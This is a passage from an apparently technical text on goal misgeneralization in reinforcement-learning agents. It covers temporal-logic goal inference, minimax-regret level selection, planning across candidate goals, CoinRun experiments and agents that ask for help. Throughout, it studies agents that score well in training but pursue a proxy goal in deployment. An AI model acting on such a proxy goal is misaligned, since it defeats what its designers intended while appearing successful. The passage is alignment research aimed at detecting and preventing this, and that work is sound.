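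LetterWorld places its letters at random in every episode, in both training and testing, so the agents can't have failed by learning a fixed place or direction, as the CoinRun agents did. If they have learned a wrong goal, they have misread the formula. This is most likely where the network has to learn what the operators mean. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) criticize LTL2Action, which feeds the formula's structure to the network, for requiring this. The training runs then act as demonstrations of what each operator means, and they can be ambiguous. An agent could read "a before b" as "a, and then b later" as long as both readings favor the same training runs.

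Jackermeier and colleagues also describe a failure that the two-score test would misclassify as goal misgeneralization. Some methods give the network one subgoal at a time. If such an agent is asked to achieve a and then b, it may achieve a in a room whose door locks behind it, so that it can't reach b. It then scores zero on the full task and full marks on F a. The same agent would go on to b in a building without locks, so testing it in a second layout would show that the problem is short-sighted planning. Their own method converts the formula into a sequence of conditions to achieve and to avoid, and lets the network take later conditions into account while it works on the current one.

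León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, tested agents on new formulas and new layouts together. They trained the agents on maps 7 to 10 squares wide and tested them on maps up to 22 wide, with at least 200,000 training instructions and 65,000 unseen ones. Some of the unseen instructions amount to separating environments. For example, an agent that had to avoid orange lava in the test had met "orange" and "lava" in training only in instructions to reach orange lava. If it had learned to approach whatever object an instruction names, it would walk into the lava.

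León and colleagues report average reward, which combines a gain of 1 for reaching the goal, a loss of 1 for breaking a condition and a small cost per step. This average cannot be used to tell an agent that heads straight for the lava from one that wanders into it. Their main result is that generalization depends on the network's design. Networks did better when one channel processed the surroundings without access to the instruction and a separate, narrow channel represented the current goal. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, so the difference comes from inductive bias. The experiment does not test whether the network can interpret the order of steps in a formula, because a conventional program splits each formula into single steps and passes them to the network one by one.

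### A proposed experiment on the corridor

In Shah and colleagues' sphere world, the order came from a partner, and nobody had listed the rival goals beforehand. The corridor lets us train a network on an ambiguous temporal task with a complete list of rival goals, at least within one formula language. The experiment described below is a proposal and has no results.

1. **Training levels.** A single straight corridor would teach the network only to walk forward. The training levels should be mazes with many turns and dead ends, in which exactly one path joins any two squares. Kruskal's algorithm, which generated Langosco and colleagues' mazes, can produce these. The key, the lamp and the exit always lie in that order on the path to the exit, so all fifteen goals have the same best plan.
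2. **Reward.** The agent earns the reward for the intended goal described above, and it ends each run with a "stop" action. If reaching the exit ended the run, as touching the coin does in CoinRun, an agent that wanted to leave first and fetch the key afterwards could never show it.
3. **Memory.** The agent has to know whether it already has the key. A network with memory is safer than a picture of the key on the screen, given what happened with the inventory in Keys and Chests.
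4. **Seeds.** Twenty agents would cost about 600 hours of computing at the rate of Langosco and colleagues' runs. The pictures for the three objects should change places between groups of agents, so that a liking for one colour or shape does not pass for a liking for one event.
5. **Test layouts.** The agents then run in the open room, the open room without the lamp, and a maze with a fork, described below.
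6. **Scoring.** The experimenter scores every run for all fifteen goals and keeps the results of each agent separate.

The open room has to be larger than the four-by-four version. With the exit one step from the start, a robot moving at random would often reach it and stop there, so a capability failure would look like the robot had learned F c. Multiplying all the distances by ten makes that much less likely. A randomly acting agent in the same room should also serve as a baseline, like the invisible coin.

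An open room also looks nothing like a maze, so the network may fail in it for lack of skill. The forked maze is a smaller change. The path passes the lamp and then divides, with the exit a short way down one branch and the key further down the other. A planner with the intended goal fetches the key before going to the exit, producing bac. Two other goals, which also require the lamp, produce the same run. Six goals produce bc or bca, which violate the intended goal. The remaining six contain "a before b" and cannot be satisfied here, since the lamp comes before the fork. Removing the lamp from this maze then separates the intended goal from the two that produce the same run.

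The experiment can predict very little about how a network would behave if it had learned one of the six impossible goals. A planner can stay put when its goal is impossible, but a trained policy produces some action in every situation, and it never encountered an unreachable goal in training. Distinguishing those goals requires a layout where they can be reached, but only by a longer route, such as the one with a side passage around the lamp.

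Each agent's skills need to be tested separately from its goal. Following Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, the experimenter could copy each trained agent, give the copies a little extra training on each of the fifteen goals in open rooms, and compare how fast they learn with how fast an untrained network learns. If an agent learns "key, then exit" almost immediately, it already had the skills, so its earlier failure to do this was due to its goal.

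The selection rules for formulas predict different runs in the open room. A network that behaved as if it preferred short formulas would produce c, and one that behaved as if it preferred strict formulas would produce abc. The share of the twenty agents that ends up with each goal would measure the inductive bias of this network and training method in terms of formulas. An agent might also produce bc in the forked maze and ac in the open room. None of the fifteen goals leads to both runs, so the experimenter would have to look for a goal outside the language or accept that the agent acts on different goals in different places.

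## Removing wrong goals with further demonstrations, counterexamples and training levels

If the corridor experiment finds agents that walk out without the key, the designer has to add something to the training that does not fit their goal. When goals are written as formulas, we can count exactly how many each addition removes.

### Further successes

The demonstration abc leaves 40 possible goals, 15 of which require the exit. Suppose the person next works in the corridor where the lamp comes first, and succeeds with the run bac. This run violates the constraint "a before b", so it rules out every goal that includes that constraint. Five constraints hold on both runs, and they combine into 25 distinct goals, 9 of which require the exit.

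A third success, ac, contradicts F b and "b before c". Only F a, F c and "a before c" hold on all three runs. They form eight conjunctions but seven distinct goals, because F c with "a before c" already requires the key. Three of the seven require the exit:

- F c (leave);
- F c with F a (take the key and leave, in either order);
- F c with "a before c", the intended goal.

More successful demonstrations cannot rule out the two looser goals, because every run that achieves the intended goal also satisfies them.

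### Failed runs

A failed run can remove wrong goals. Suppose the robot leaves, comes back for the key and stops, and the person marks this run, ca, as a failure. Any goal that ca satisfies must then be wrong, which rules out F c and "key and exit in either order". The intended goal is the only one left that requires the exit.

| Evidence so far | Goals left | Of these, goals that require the exit |
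|---|---|---|
| Success abc | 40 | 15 |
| Also success bac | 25 | 9 |
| Also success ac | 7 | 3 |
| Also failure ca | 3 | 1 |
| Also failure a | 1 | 1 |

The last row uses a failed run in which the robot takes the key and stays inside. Two goals that had survived until then, "a before c" alone and the same goal with F a, would count this run as a success because neither requires the robot to leave, so the failure rules them out. A learner that assumes the person takes no unnecessary steps doesn't need this run, since someone with either goal would have stopped long before the exit in the first corridor.

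Failed runs differ greatly in how many goals they remove. The run ca removes four of the seven because it contains everything a successful run contains, but in the wrong order. If the person had instead shown the robot stopping at the lamp (b), that would have removed only two, "true" and "a before c", neither of which requires the exit.

Failed runs cannot remove goals stricter than the intended one, just as successes cannot remove looser ones, so the person needs both kinds of run. With abc as the only success, three failures (ab, cab and bca) cut the 40 goals to six, and no further failure removes any of those. The six are the intended goal and the five stricter ones, such as "key, then lamp, then exit". Any run that fails the intended goal also fails every stricter goal, so no failed run can rule a stricter goal out.

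A failed run in the corridor does no harm. Chou and colleagues point out that asking a person to demonstrate a violation can be unsafe with a robot arm that pours drinks, because the person would have to spill the drink or hit an obstacle. Their method uses only successful demonstrations and works out from them what the person chose not to do.

### A choice that costs something

Suppose the person gives two demonstrations, abc in the corridor and ac in the open room, and no failures. Four constraints hold on both runs: F a, F c, "a before b" and "a before c". Of the fifteen goals that require the exit, six fit:

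- F c, alone or with "a before b";
- F c with F a, alone or with "a before b";
- F c with "a before c" (the intended goal), alone or with "a before b".

In the open room, the person walked six steps. Someone who only wanted to leave would have walked one, and someone who wanted the key and the exit in either order would have gone to the exit first and walked four. If the person took the shortest route, this rules out four of the six goals. The remaining two are the intended goal and a version of it with "a before b". A demonstration of bac distinguishes them.

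The trace ac is informative here because the person took extra steps solely to get the key first. If they had produced the same trace in a corridor with no lamp, where the key lies on the way to the exit, all six goals would lead to the same walk, and assuming efficiency would remove none of them.

This evidence assumes that the demonstration wastes no effort. Chou and colleagues allow for some waste with a number δ. A run that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by (1 + δ) must violate the true formula, so the learner can use it as a failure. They set δ to 0.7 for two human demonstrations on the robot arm, recorded in virtual reality. With the same δ in the open room, the threshold is 6/1.7, or about 3.5 steps. The one-step run c still counts as a failure, but the four-step run ca does not, so four of the six goals remain instead of two. In a larger room, where the key is ten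 steps from both the start and the exit, the demonstration takes 20 steps and ca takes 11. The threshold is then about 11.8 steps, so ca counts as a failure again.

In the arm experiment, the starting position mattered in the same way as the floor plan did for the mug and the coffee machine. The arm had to press a button on a tap before grasping the cup. From one of the two starting positions, going to the cup first would have been more efficient, so the algorithm rejected a formula that allowed either order. From the other, going to the cup first would have been no more efficient, so that demonstration gave no evidence about whether the order mattered.

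### Conjectured failures

A learner can also guess which runs would fail the task without assuming that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does this on a grid of coloured tiles where wind sometimes pushes the agent down. The agent slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for the recharging tile. The detour would be odd if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava. So the method labels the direct route, which the agent did not take, as a failure and looks for a small automaton (a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it) that agrees with this label.

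The method measures oddness as surprise, −ln P(demonstrations | task), under a model of an agent that usually succeeds but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. It then repeats three steps:

1. Sample a small automaton that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. Find a point where the demonstrator could have turned off, and a route from there whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
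3. Add that route to the list with the reversed label.

Each candidate's score is the size of the automaton plus the surprise, and lower is better. Every ten rounds the method returns to one of the better sets of labels, which lets it abandon a bad guess. Chou and colleagues' algorithm has no such step, so a run it wrongly treats as a failure stays on its list.

When the researchers specified beforehand that the task included recharging and avoiding lava, the method found a probable automaton with the drying rule from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Without that information, it learned both the drying rule and lava avoidance from two complete demonstrations. In both cases the automata still differed from the true one, mainly in what they accepted after a visit to the recharging tile, but the layout and the 15-step limit made this difference almost impossible to see.

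These guesses resemble the failure ca, but they have a weaker basis. The person knows that ca is a failure, whereas the learner infers that the guessed cases are failures because the person did something else. The person may have had a reason that no proposition records, such as a wet floor by the exit.

### Why one counterexample is not enough for a network

A formula either fits a run or does not, so a single run can remove it for good. Training a network has no corresponding step, because the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. A network that walks past the key in one open room among 100,000 corridors lowers that average by at most 0.00001.

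The first theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise. As before, φ is the true goal and ψ is the proxy. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and V^φ(π; T) is the average return of policy π under φ over the training levels T. A level is C-distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lower the return under φ by more than C, and non-distinguishing otherwise. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels D.

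Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it finds some policy within ε of the best average. The theorem holds that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which all of the following are true:

- V^φ(π; T) ≥ max V^φ(·; T) − ε, so π counts as successfully trained;
- V^ψ(π; D) = max V^ψ(·; D), so π pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment;
- V^φ(π; D) < max V^φ(·; D) − βC, so π does badly at the true goal there.

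The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in the distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. In the other training levels it scores as well as the best policy. In the distinguishing levels it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so its average falls short by at most α, which is within the tolerance because α ≤ ε.

If ε = 0.01 and there are a million training levels, 10,000 might be open rooms and the rest corridors. A robot that always heads straight for the exit gets zero return in the open rooms, where the best return is 0.994, so its average return is 0.0099 below the best possible. This shortfall is less than ε, so the robot passes even though its goal leads to the wrong behavior in 10,000 levels.

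If α is greater than ε, the theorem gives no guarantee either way, because the shortfall also depends on how much the proxy loses in each level. A robot whose goal is "key, then lamp, then exit" loses only 0.002 in the open room, so even if every training level were an open room, this goal would stay within a tolerance of 0.01. The theorem shows that the training objective permits a bad policy, not that training will find one. Which permitted policy a network learns depends on its inductive bias.

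### Training on the worst levels

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what is possible. An adversary, which is a second program, chooses the mix of levels Λ to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make that worst case as small as possible. Regret is

G^φ(π; Λ) = max V^φ(·; Λ) − V^φ(π; Λ)

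and the agent looks for a policy whose largest regret over all mixes Λ is within ε of the smallest achievable. Their second theorem holds that every such policy satisfies

V^φ(π; D) ≥ max V^φ(·; D) − ε

for any deployment mix D made of levels available to the adversary. The share α has dropped out.

The regret on D cannot exceed the regret on the worst mix, which is within ε of the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. That smallest value is zero, because a policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in each one. So the regret on D is at most ε.

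For a robot that ignores the key, the adversary would fill the training set with open rooms until the robot stopped ignoring it. If the robot then learned one of the goals that require the lamp, rooms without a lamp would have the highest regret. For the twin with "a before b", corridors in the order b, a, c would have the highest regret. Nobody has to identify the proxy or recognise the levels that expose it.

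The theorem bounds the lost reward, and a policy can meet the bound while pursuing another goal, provided that the difference costs no more than ε. It also has conditions:

- The adversary must be able to produce the relevant levels. If it can only rearrange corridors of the original kind, F c has zero regret in all of them.
- An adversary that finds a mix only within η of the worst weakens the bound from ε to ε + η.
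- A robot that cannot tell which level it is in may be unable to act optimally in all of them. The smallest worst-case regret is then above zero, and the bound weakens if the deployment levels are easier in this respect than the worst mix.
- The reward has to be right in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this and note that it can fail in practice.

The last condition is hard to meet. If a designer who was thinking only of corridors wrote the rule "1 for reaching the exit", a robot that walks straight out of the open room has zero regret, so this failure never leads the adversary to select that room. Searching for unusual levels also means training on the levels where the designer is least likely to have checked the rule.

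### How many separating levels ordinary training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds, each with a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze. The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws new training levels at random from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested every agent mostly on distinguishing levels.

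| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but earned a high proxy return in the distinguishing levels, which suggests goal misgeneralization. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish world.

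The figures depend on design choices, so they do not transfer directly to other tasks. In the dish world, the researchers showed the agent the dish's position six times over and the cheese's once, to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. Still, agents in the other two worlds failed even with several distinguishing levels in every hundred, far more than the single run that is enough to remove a formula. By the argument behind the first theorem, an agent that ignores the cheese in 5% of mazes loses at most 5% of its possible reward, and ordinary training evidently did not correct a shortfall of about this size in the corner maze.

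In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when the coin was displaced in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this prevented the failure, but that overstates the result, because larger shares reduced the failure further. Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 2%, so their study does not show how small the share can be before ordinary training starts to fail.

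Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment suggests that the kind of variety in training levels also matters. As they widened the region in which the cheese could appear, up to size 16, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around can find nearby cheese with little delay. Almost all of the training levels in a small region distinguish the two goals in principle, but each gives the mouse little incentive to change its behavior.

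### What regret-based selection changes, and where it fails

The researchers compared two ways of choosing levels by regret. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mix as ordinary training, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

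Each method needs an estimate of regret, and they tried two:

- An exact one computes the best possible return with a graph algorithm and subtracts the agent's current average.
- A practical one replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level.

Selecting levels by regret usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the underlying mix. In the corner maze, every regret-based method led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels in the mix were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret led to the intended behaviour in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with the practical estimate of regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

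Replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn, so it doesn't help when the training mix contains no distinguishing levels. ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization in that case, but only in additional experiments where its changes to levels could create distinguishing ones. The designer therefore has to include the right kind of change, which is easier than naming the proxy but still requires some idea of what might vary.

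A different problem arose in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have ten keys but only three chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by luck. The highest return recorded is then below the highest possible, and the estimate makes the regret look small in these levels.

The open room is an extreme case of this problem. A robot that always walks straight out has earned zero on every visit, so its best and current returns are both zero. The practical estimate of its regret is therefore also zero, although the true regret is 0.994. The selection program treats the room like one that nobody can solve and drops it from the store. If the robot had happened to take the key first even once, the room would have stayed in the store.

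The exact estimate does not have this problem, but it requires a program that can already solve every level. For each keys-and-chests level, the researchers' program went through 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which was feasible in a small maze. In tasks where nobody can compute the best return, designers must rely on estimates, and the second theorem's guarantee then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

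### Describing the task in words

All of these methods add evidence about the reward. A master's thesis that Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite instead tries to change the learner's inductive bias by giving the agent a natural-language description of its task.

The argument for instructing the robot in words is that a reward gives very little information about the task. In the original corridor, a robot with any of the fifteen goals receives the same reward. A sentence such as "take the key, then leave" excludes most of those goals, and it also applies in rooms the designer never built. Formulas given as input have the same advantage, but people find sentences easier to write.

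The sentence still has to affect what the network does. If every training run with that sentence takes place in the original corridor, the robot can ignore the sentence, walk to the exit and earn full reward. Training therefore has to include several instructions that require different behaviour in the same place. For instance, "take the key and stop" and "leave" would force the robot to use at least part of its instructions. But "leave" and "take the key, then leave" produce the same walk in the corridor, so the robot could still treat them as the same task. To tell them apart in the open room, it would have to combine what it learned from other instructions, and the agents given unfamiliar formulas in the previous section often failed to do this.

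A network pretrained on large amounts of human text starts with some understanding of the words, which should favour the intended reading but does not guarantee it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, Gopher asked needless questions even though the prompt said in plain English when the computer should answer.

The words can also be ambiguous. "Take the key and leave" does not specify whether the robot may step outside first, and neither version of the instruction mentions the lamp. A formula without F b allows the robot to ignore the lamp, but a person who doesn't mention it may have assumed that the robot would switch it on.

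## Acting while several goals still fit

The robot may have to act before anyone can give it more evidence. Suppose it stands in the open room, where the exit is near and the key is far, and fifteen goals still fit its walk down the corridor. A planner can use the probability the learner gives each goal to look for a run that does well across all of them, so the robot does not have to choose one.

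### Four ways to satisfy a set of formulas

Satisfying a set of formulas can mean several things, and Shah, Li and Shah, who built the table-setting robot, propose four criteria. P(φ) is the probability of formula φ, and the score s(α, φ) is 1 if the trace α satisfies φ and −1 if it does not. Each criterion defines a reward for the whole trace.

| Criterion | Reward for the trace α |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(α, φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula |
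| Maximum coverage | Σ s(α, φ) over all formulas in the set |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(α, φ) over all formulas in the set |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(α, φ) over the most probable formulas only, taken in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ |

The "most likely" criterion takes the least computation, because the planner follows only one formula. Maximum coverage ignores the probabilities, which suits formulas written by several experts whose opinions count equally. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, Shah, Li and Shah recommend minimum regret, since the probabilities then summarise the evidence. The name is a little misleading, because the criterion uses an average, not the worst case. The chance-constrained version saves computing time by dropping the unlikely formulas, but allows a probability δ of failure.

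The criteria lead to different behavior when formulas conflict. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can visit three places. One formula, with probability 0.05, requires the first place and forbids the third. Another, with probability 0.15, requires the second and also forbids the third. The last, with probability 0.8, requires the third. An agent that maximizes coverage visits the first two places and so violates the last formula, which is four times as probable as the other two together. An agent that minimizes regret goes to the third place.

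To plan for a set of formulas, the planner must track what each one still requires. For example, once the robot has the key, "F c with a before c" reduces to F c. Shah, Li and Shah run a tracker for each formula side by side and treat their combined state as part of the environment, so that ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. For setting the table, 25 formulas gave 3,025 combined states. The table itself had 256 possible states, so the learning problem had 774,400 states in total.

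That set came from 30 demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable in it. In 20,000 simulated runs, the agent that planned for the most likely formula broke the true rules 10,080 times, because that formula lacked one of the required orderings. The minimum-regret agent broke them 3 times. A chance-constrained agent with δ = 0.3 broke them only 13 times, even though the three formulas it planned for didn't include the true one. The missing ordering must have been in at least one of the other two formulas, so a planner can follow a required rule without having identified the true goal.

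Caution made the agent's behavior less varied. There are 6,720 valid orders for placing the eight pieces, and the minimum-regret agent used 1,962 different orders, while the agent with δ = 0.3 used 4,882. This doesn't matter when setting a dinner table, but in a tighter space a cautious agent could rule out the only routes that work.

### Fifteen goals in the open room

Suppose the fifteen goals are equally probable. The table shows how many of them some of the possible runs satisfy.

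| Run | Steps | Goals satisfied, of 15 | Meets the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | No |
| ca | 4 | 4 | No |
| ac | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| cab | 7 | 7 | No |
| abc | 8 | 15 | Yes |

The run abc satisfies all fifteen goals because each was kept for fitting that trace. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both select abc, which takes two more steps than ac, the best run for the intended goal. Under the most-likely criterion, all fifteen goals are tied, and if the tie is broken in favor of F c, the robot leaves without the key.

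If someone removes the lamp, nine of the goals become impossible. Of the rest, ac satisfies six, ca four and c two. Because ca satisfies every goal that c does, and ac satisfies every goal that ca does, ac has the lowest regret whatever the exact probabilities, provided the intended goal has some probability. The robot takes the key and leaves, as the person wanted, without having worked out that this was the goal.

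Maximum coverage doesn't always work. If the lamp is put back and the robot's battery lasts seven steps, abc is out of reach, and cab satisfies seven goals while ac satisfies six. The rule then sends the robot out of the exit first, then to the key, then to the lamp, which violates the intended goal. The one-goal margin also depends on how the formulas are counted. Before the computer merged formulas with the same meaning, there were 32 conjunctions that required the exit, and ac and cab tied at eight each.

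Numerical rewards have the same problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study an agent that has to carry an expert's behaviour into a new environment when many rewards explain that behaviour. They show that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed bounds makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, and they construct weights without this bias. The agent can then find the best policy on average by planning with the average of all the rewards that fit, because the best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on what the agent chooses.

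### Planning for the worst case

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), does without weights. Let R be the set of rewards that fit the evidence and L(r, x) the loss from choosing plan x if r is the true reward, meaning the best possible return under r minus the return of x. The robust choice is the plan with the smallest worst-case loss:

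x* = argmin over x of [ max over r in R of L(r, x) ]

With the same discounted reward as before, the robot in the open room again chooses abc. It loses at most 0.007, which happens if the goal was only to leave.

Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task, and it can be computed before the robot moves. With the seven-step battery, every fixed plan has a worst-case loss of at least 0.996, and choosing at random among ac, cab and bca only reduces the worst expected loss to about 0.66. One walk down a corridor is not enough evidence for that task, and in such cases Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

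The calculation is hard in general, and their algorithm solves only the narrower problem of determining how much better one policy is than another. In their other paper, they also warn that worst-case planning can be too conservative. Neither is much of a problem with fifteen formulas and a small room, where the important requirement is that the set contains the true goal.

### When the lamp has become dangerous

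Suppose the lamp in the open room has a damaged wire, and switching it on starts a fire. No formula on the list mentions this danger. The run abc still satisfies all fifteen goals with a worst-case loss of 0.007, so the cautious robot switches the lamp on. A careless robot that had guessed F c would have left it alone. Caution leads to the fire here because nine goals count in favour of switching on the lamp and none counts against it.

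Adding prohibitions to the language does not help by itself. The demonstration rules out "never switch on the lamp", which is false on abc. A conditional rule, "never switch on the lamp while it is damaged", survives, but only if someone recorded whether the lamp is damaged. Each of the fifteen goals then comes in two versions, with the rule and without. Of these thirty, abc satisfies fifteen and ac satisfies twelve, so maximizing coverage still means executing abc and starting the fire.

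Minimum regret does better only if the learner already assigns the rule a high probability. Let q be the probability of the rule, independent of the other constraints. The run abc satisfies the true formula with probability 1 − q, and ac does so with probability 6/15, or 0.4, whatever q is, so the robot avoids the lamp only if q is above 0.6. Most people would want it to avoid the lamp at a much smaller q, but the criterion scores an unlit lamp and a fire the same, at −1. Someone has to specify that a fire is worse, because the demonstration doesn't show it.

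Once the rule is on the list, worst-case planning at least gives a warning, because the smallest worst-case loss of any single plan rises from 0.007 to 0.997. Any run that uses the lamp fails one version of F c, and any run that avoids the lamp fails the goals that require it.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

A neural agent doesn't come with a list of candidate goals, so researchers have to extract them from data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues proposed a way to do this for predictors. They train several predictors that are all accurate on the training data but disagree on inputs from the new setting, then pick one using a little extra information, such as the correct answers for a few of those inputs.

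The 2023 paper *CoinRun* applied the idea to the game in which agents run past a displaced coin. The agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared the recordings with the training data and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

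The researchers trained a "prudent" agent to maximise the average of the two hypothesised rewards, which minimises regret when both goals are equally probable. For the other agent, a person would look at two images, each typical of a high score under one hypothesis, and pick the one that matched the intended goal. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

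| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent (average of both rewards) | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The prudent agent got about half the benefit it would have gained from the person's answer, without asking for it. As in the open room, an agent can often meet both goals in one run. Doing so may be harder in CoinRun. If touching the coin ends the level, as it did in training, an agent pursuing both goals has to reach the end first and then come back for the coin.

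The evidence is thin. ACE is proprietary, and researchers at Aligned AI, the company that owns it, co-wrote the paper. The paper covers one game, and even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the subtitle is about solving goal misgeneralisation. The method also needs recordings from levels where the coin has moved, because the two hypotheses agree in all the others.

Later work has mostly concerned that last requirement. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) returned to the case where the misleading feature matches the right one in every labelled example, as leaving matches "key, then exit" in the corridor. Its method again learns a set of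 concepts that fit the labelled data and differ on unlabelled inputs.

### Asking an expert

If designers can't train the agent before deployment in environments that separate the possible goals, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that they may need different assumptions, and points to agents that ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by training one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with displaced coins. The first agent then played 1,000 displaced-coin levels, and the expert chose the action whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold.

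Five versions used the agent's probabilities for its next action to decide when it should ask for help. For instance, an agent might ask when even its most likely action had a low probability. All five did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. An agent that has learned to run right is quite sure of its next action while running right, so its confidence is little evidence that it has the correct goal.

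Two other versions asked for help when the scene looked unusual compared with training. They did better than the five versions based on action probabilities, but no better than an agent that asked at random moments. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because some come early, while the expert can still steer towards the coin.

They then trained a program to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves. No real designer could do this, but it let them estimate how much improvement was still possible. Given the raw image, the program asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it outscored even the expert playing alone. Given only the first agent's internal representation, it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

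Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, was again hard to beat. To choose a threshold without an expert available, they had an undertrained copy of the agent ask the finished agent for help on the training levels. This procedure requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do after deployment, and they left out environments where they could not build a suitable copy. Their CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels but not the relation between the coin and the end of the level, so it is better evidence about capability failures than about wrong goals.

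Theoretical work also supports asking for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice. A mentor who shows what they would do in the current state solves this problem. The researchers prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and how often it asks for help can both shrink towards zero over time, even if some mistakes are permanent.

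The proof requires a measure of distance between situations under which what the agent learns in one situation holds approximately in nearby ones. The agent asks for help when it is far from any familiar situation. A robot that did this might ask about the damaged lamp, which none of the fifteen goals would prompt it to do. But a frayed wire changes only a few pixels in a camera image, so a distance measured in pixels would place the damaged lamp very close to an undamaged one.

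Timing matters most when actions can't be undone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which is about language-model agents with access to tools, points out that an early irreversible action can determine which corrections remain possible, and that later steps build on any assumption the agent failed to check.

A computer can work out when the robot with the list should ask. With a full battery, the robot doesn't need to ask, because abc satisfies every goal. With only seven steps, it should ask before it moves, because the first step towards the exit already rules out "key before exit". If it asks whether the key has to come first and the answer is yes, it needs no further questions. Six goals then remain. Four of them need eight steps, more than the battery allows, and ac satisfies the other two.

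## What observed behaviour cannot settle, in formulas and in neural agents

The robot in the open room could ask someone its question, but a learner without that help has only behaviour to go on. Researchers have proved limits on what behaviour can settle for a learner that infers a formula from traces, for one that infers a reward from an expert's actions, and for a developer who trains an agent by scoring what it does. The proofs rest on different assumptions, so a remedy that works in one setting can fail in another.

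### An endless supply of good examples

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem, which Roy and colleagues cite, concerns languages, meaning sets of strings. A goal is a language in this sense because it corresponds to the set of traces that satisfy it. Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of traces that satisfy the goal, and guesses the goal after each one. Every such trace eventually appears, in any order and with any repetitions. The learner identifies the goal "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

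Gold proved that if a class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify every language in it in the limit from positive examples alone. The temporal formulas form such a class, because a formula using "next" can describe any finite list of traces step by step, and infinitely many traces satisfy "true".

The proof uses a family of goals. Let b now stand for one flip of the lamp switch. G₀ is to leave without touching the switch, G₁ allows at most one flip before leaving, G₂ allows at most two, and so on, while G∞ allows any number. The traces for G₂ are c, bc and bbc.

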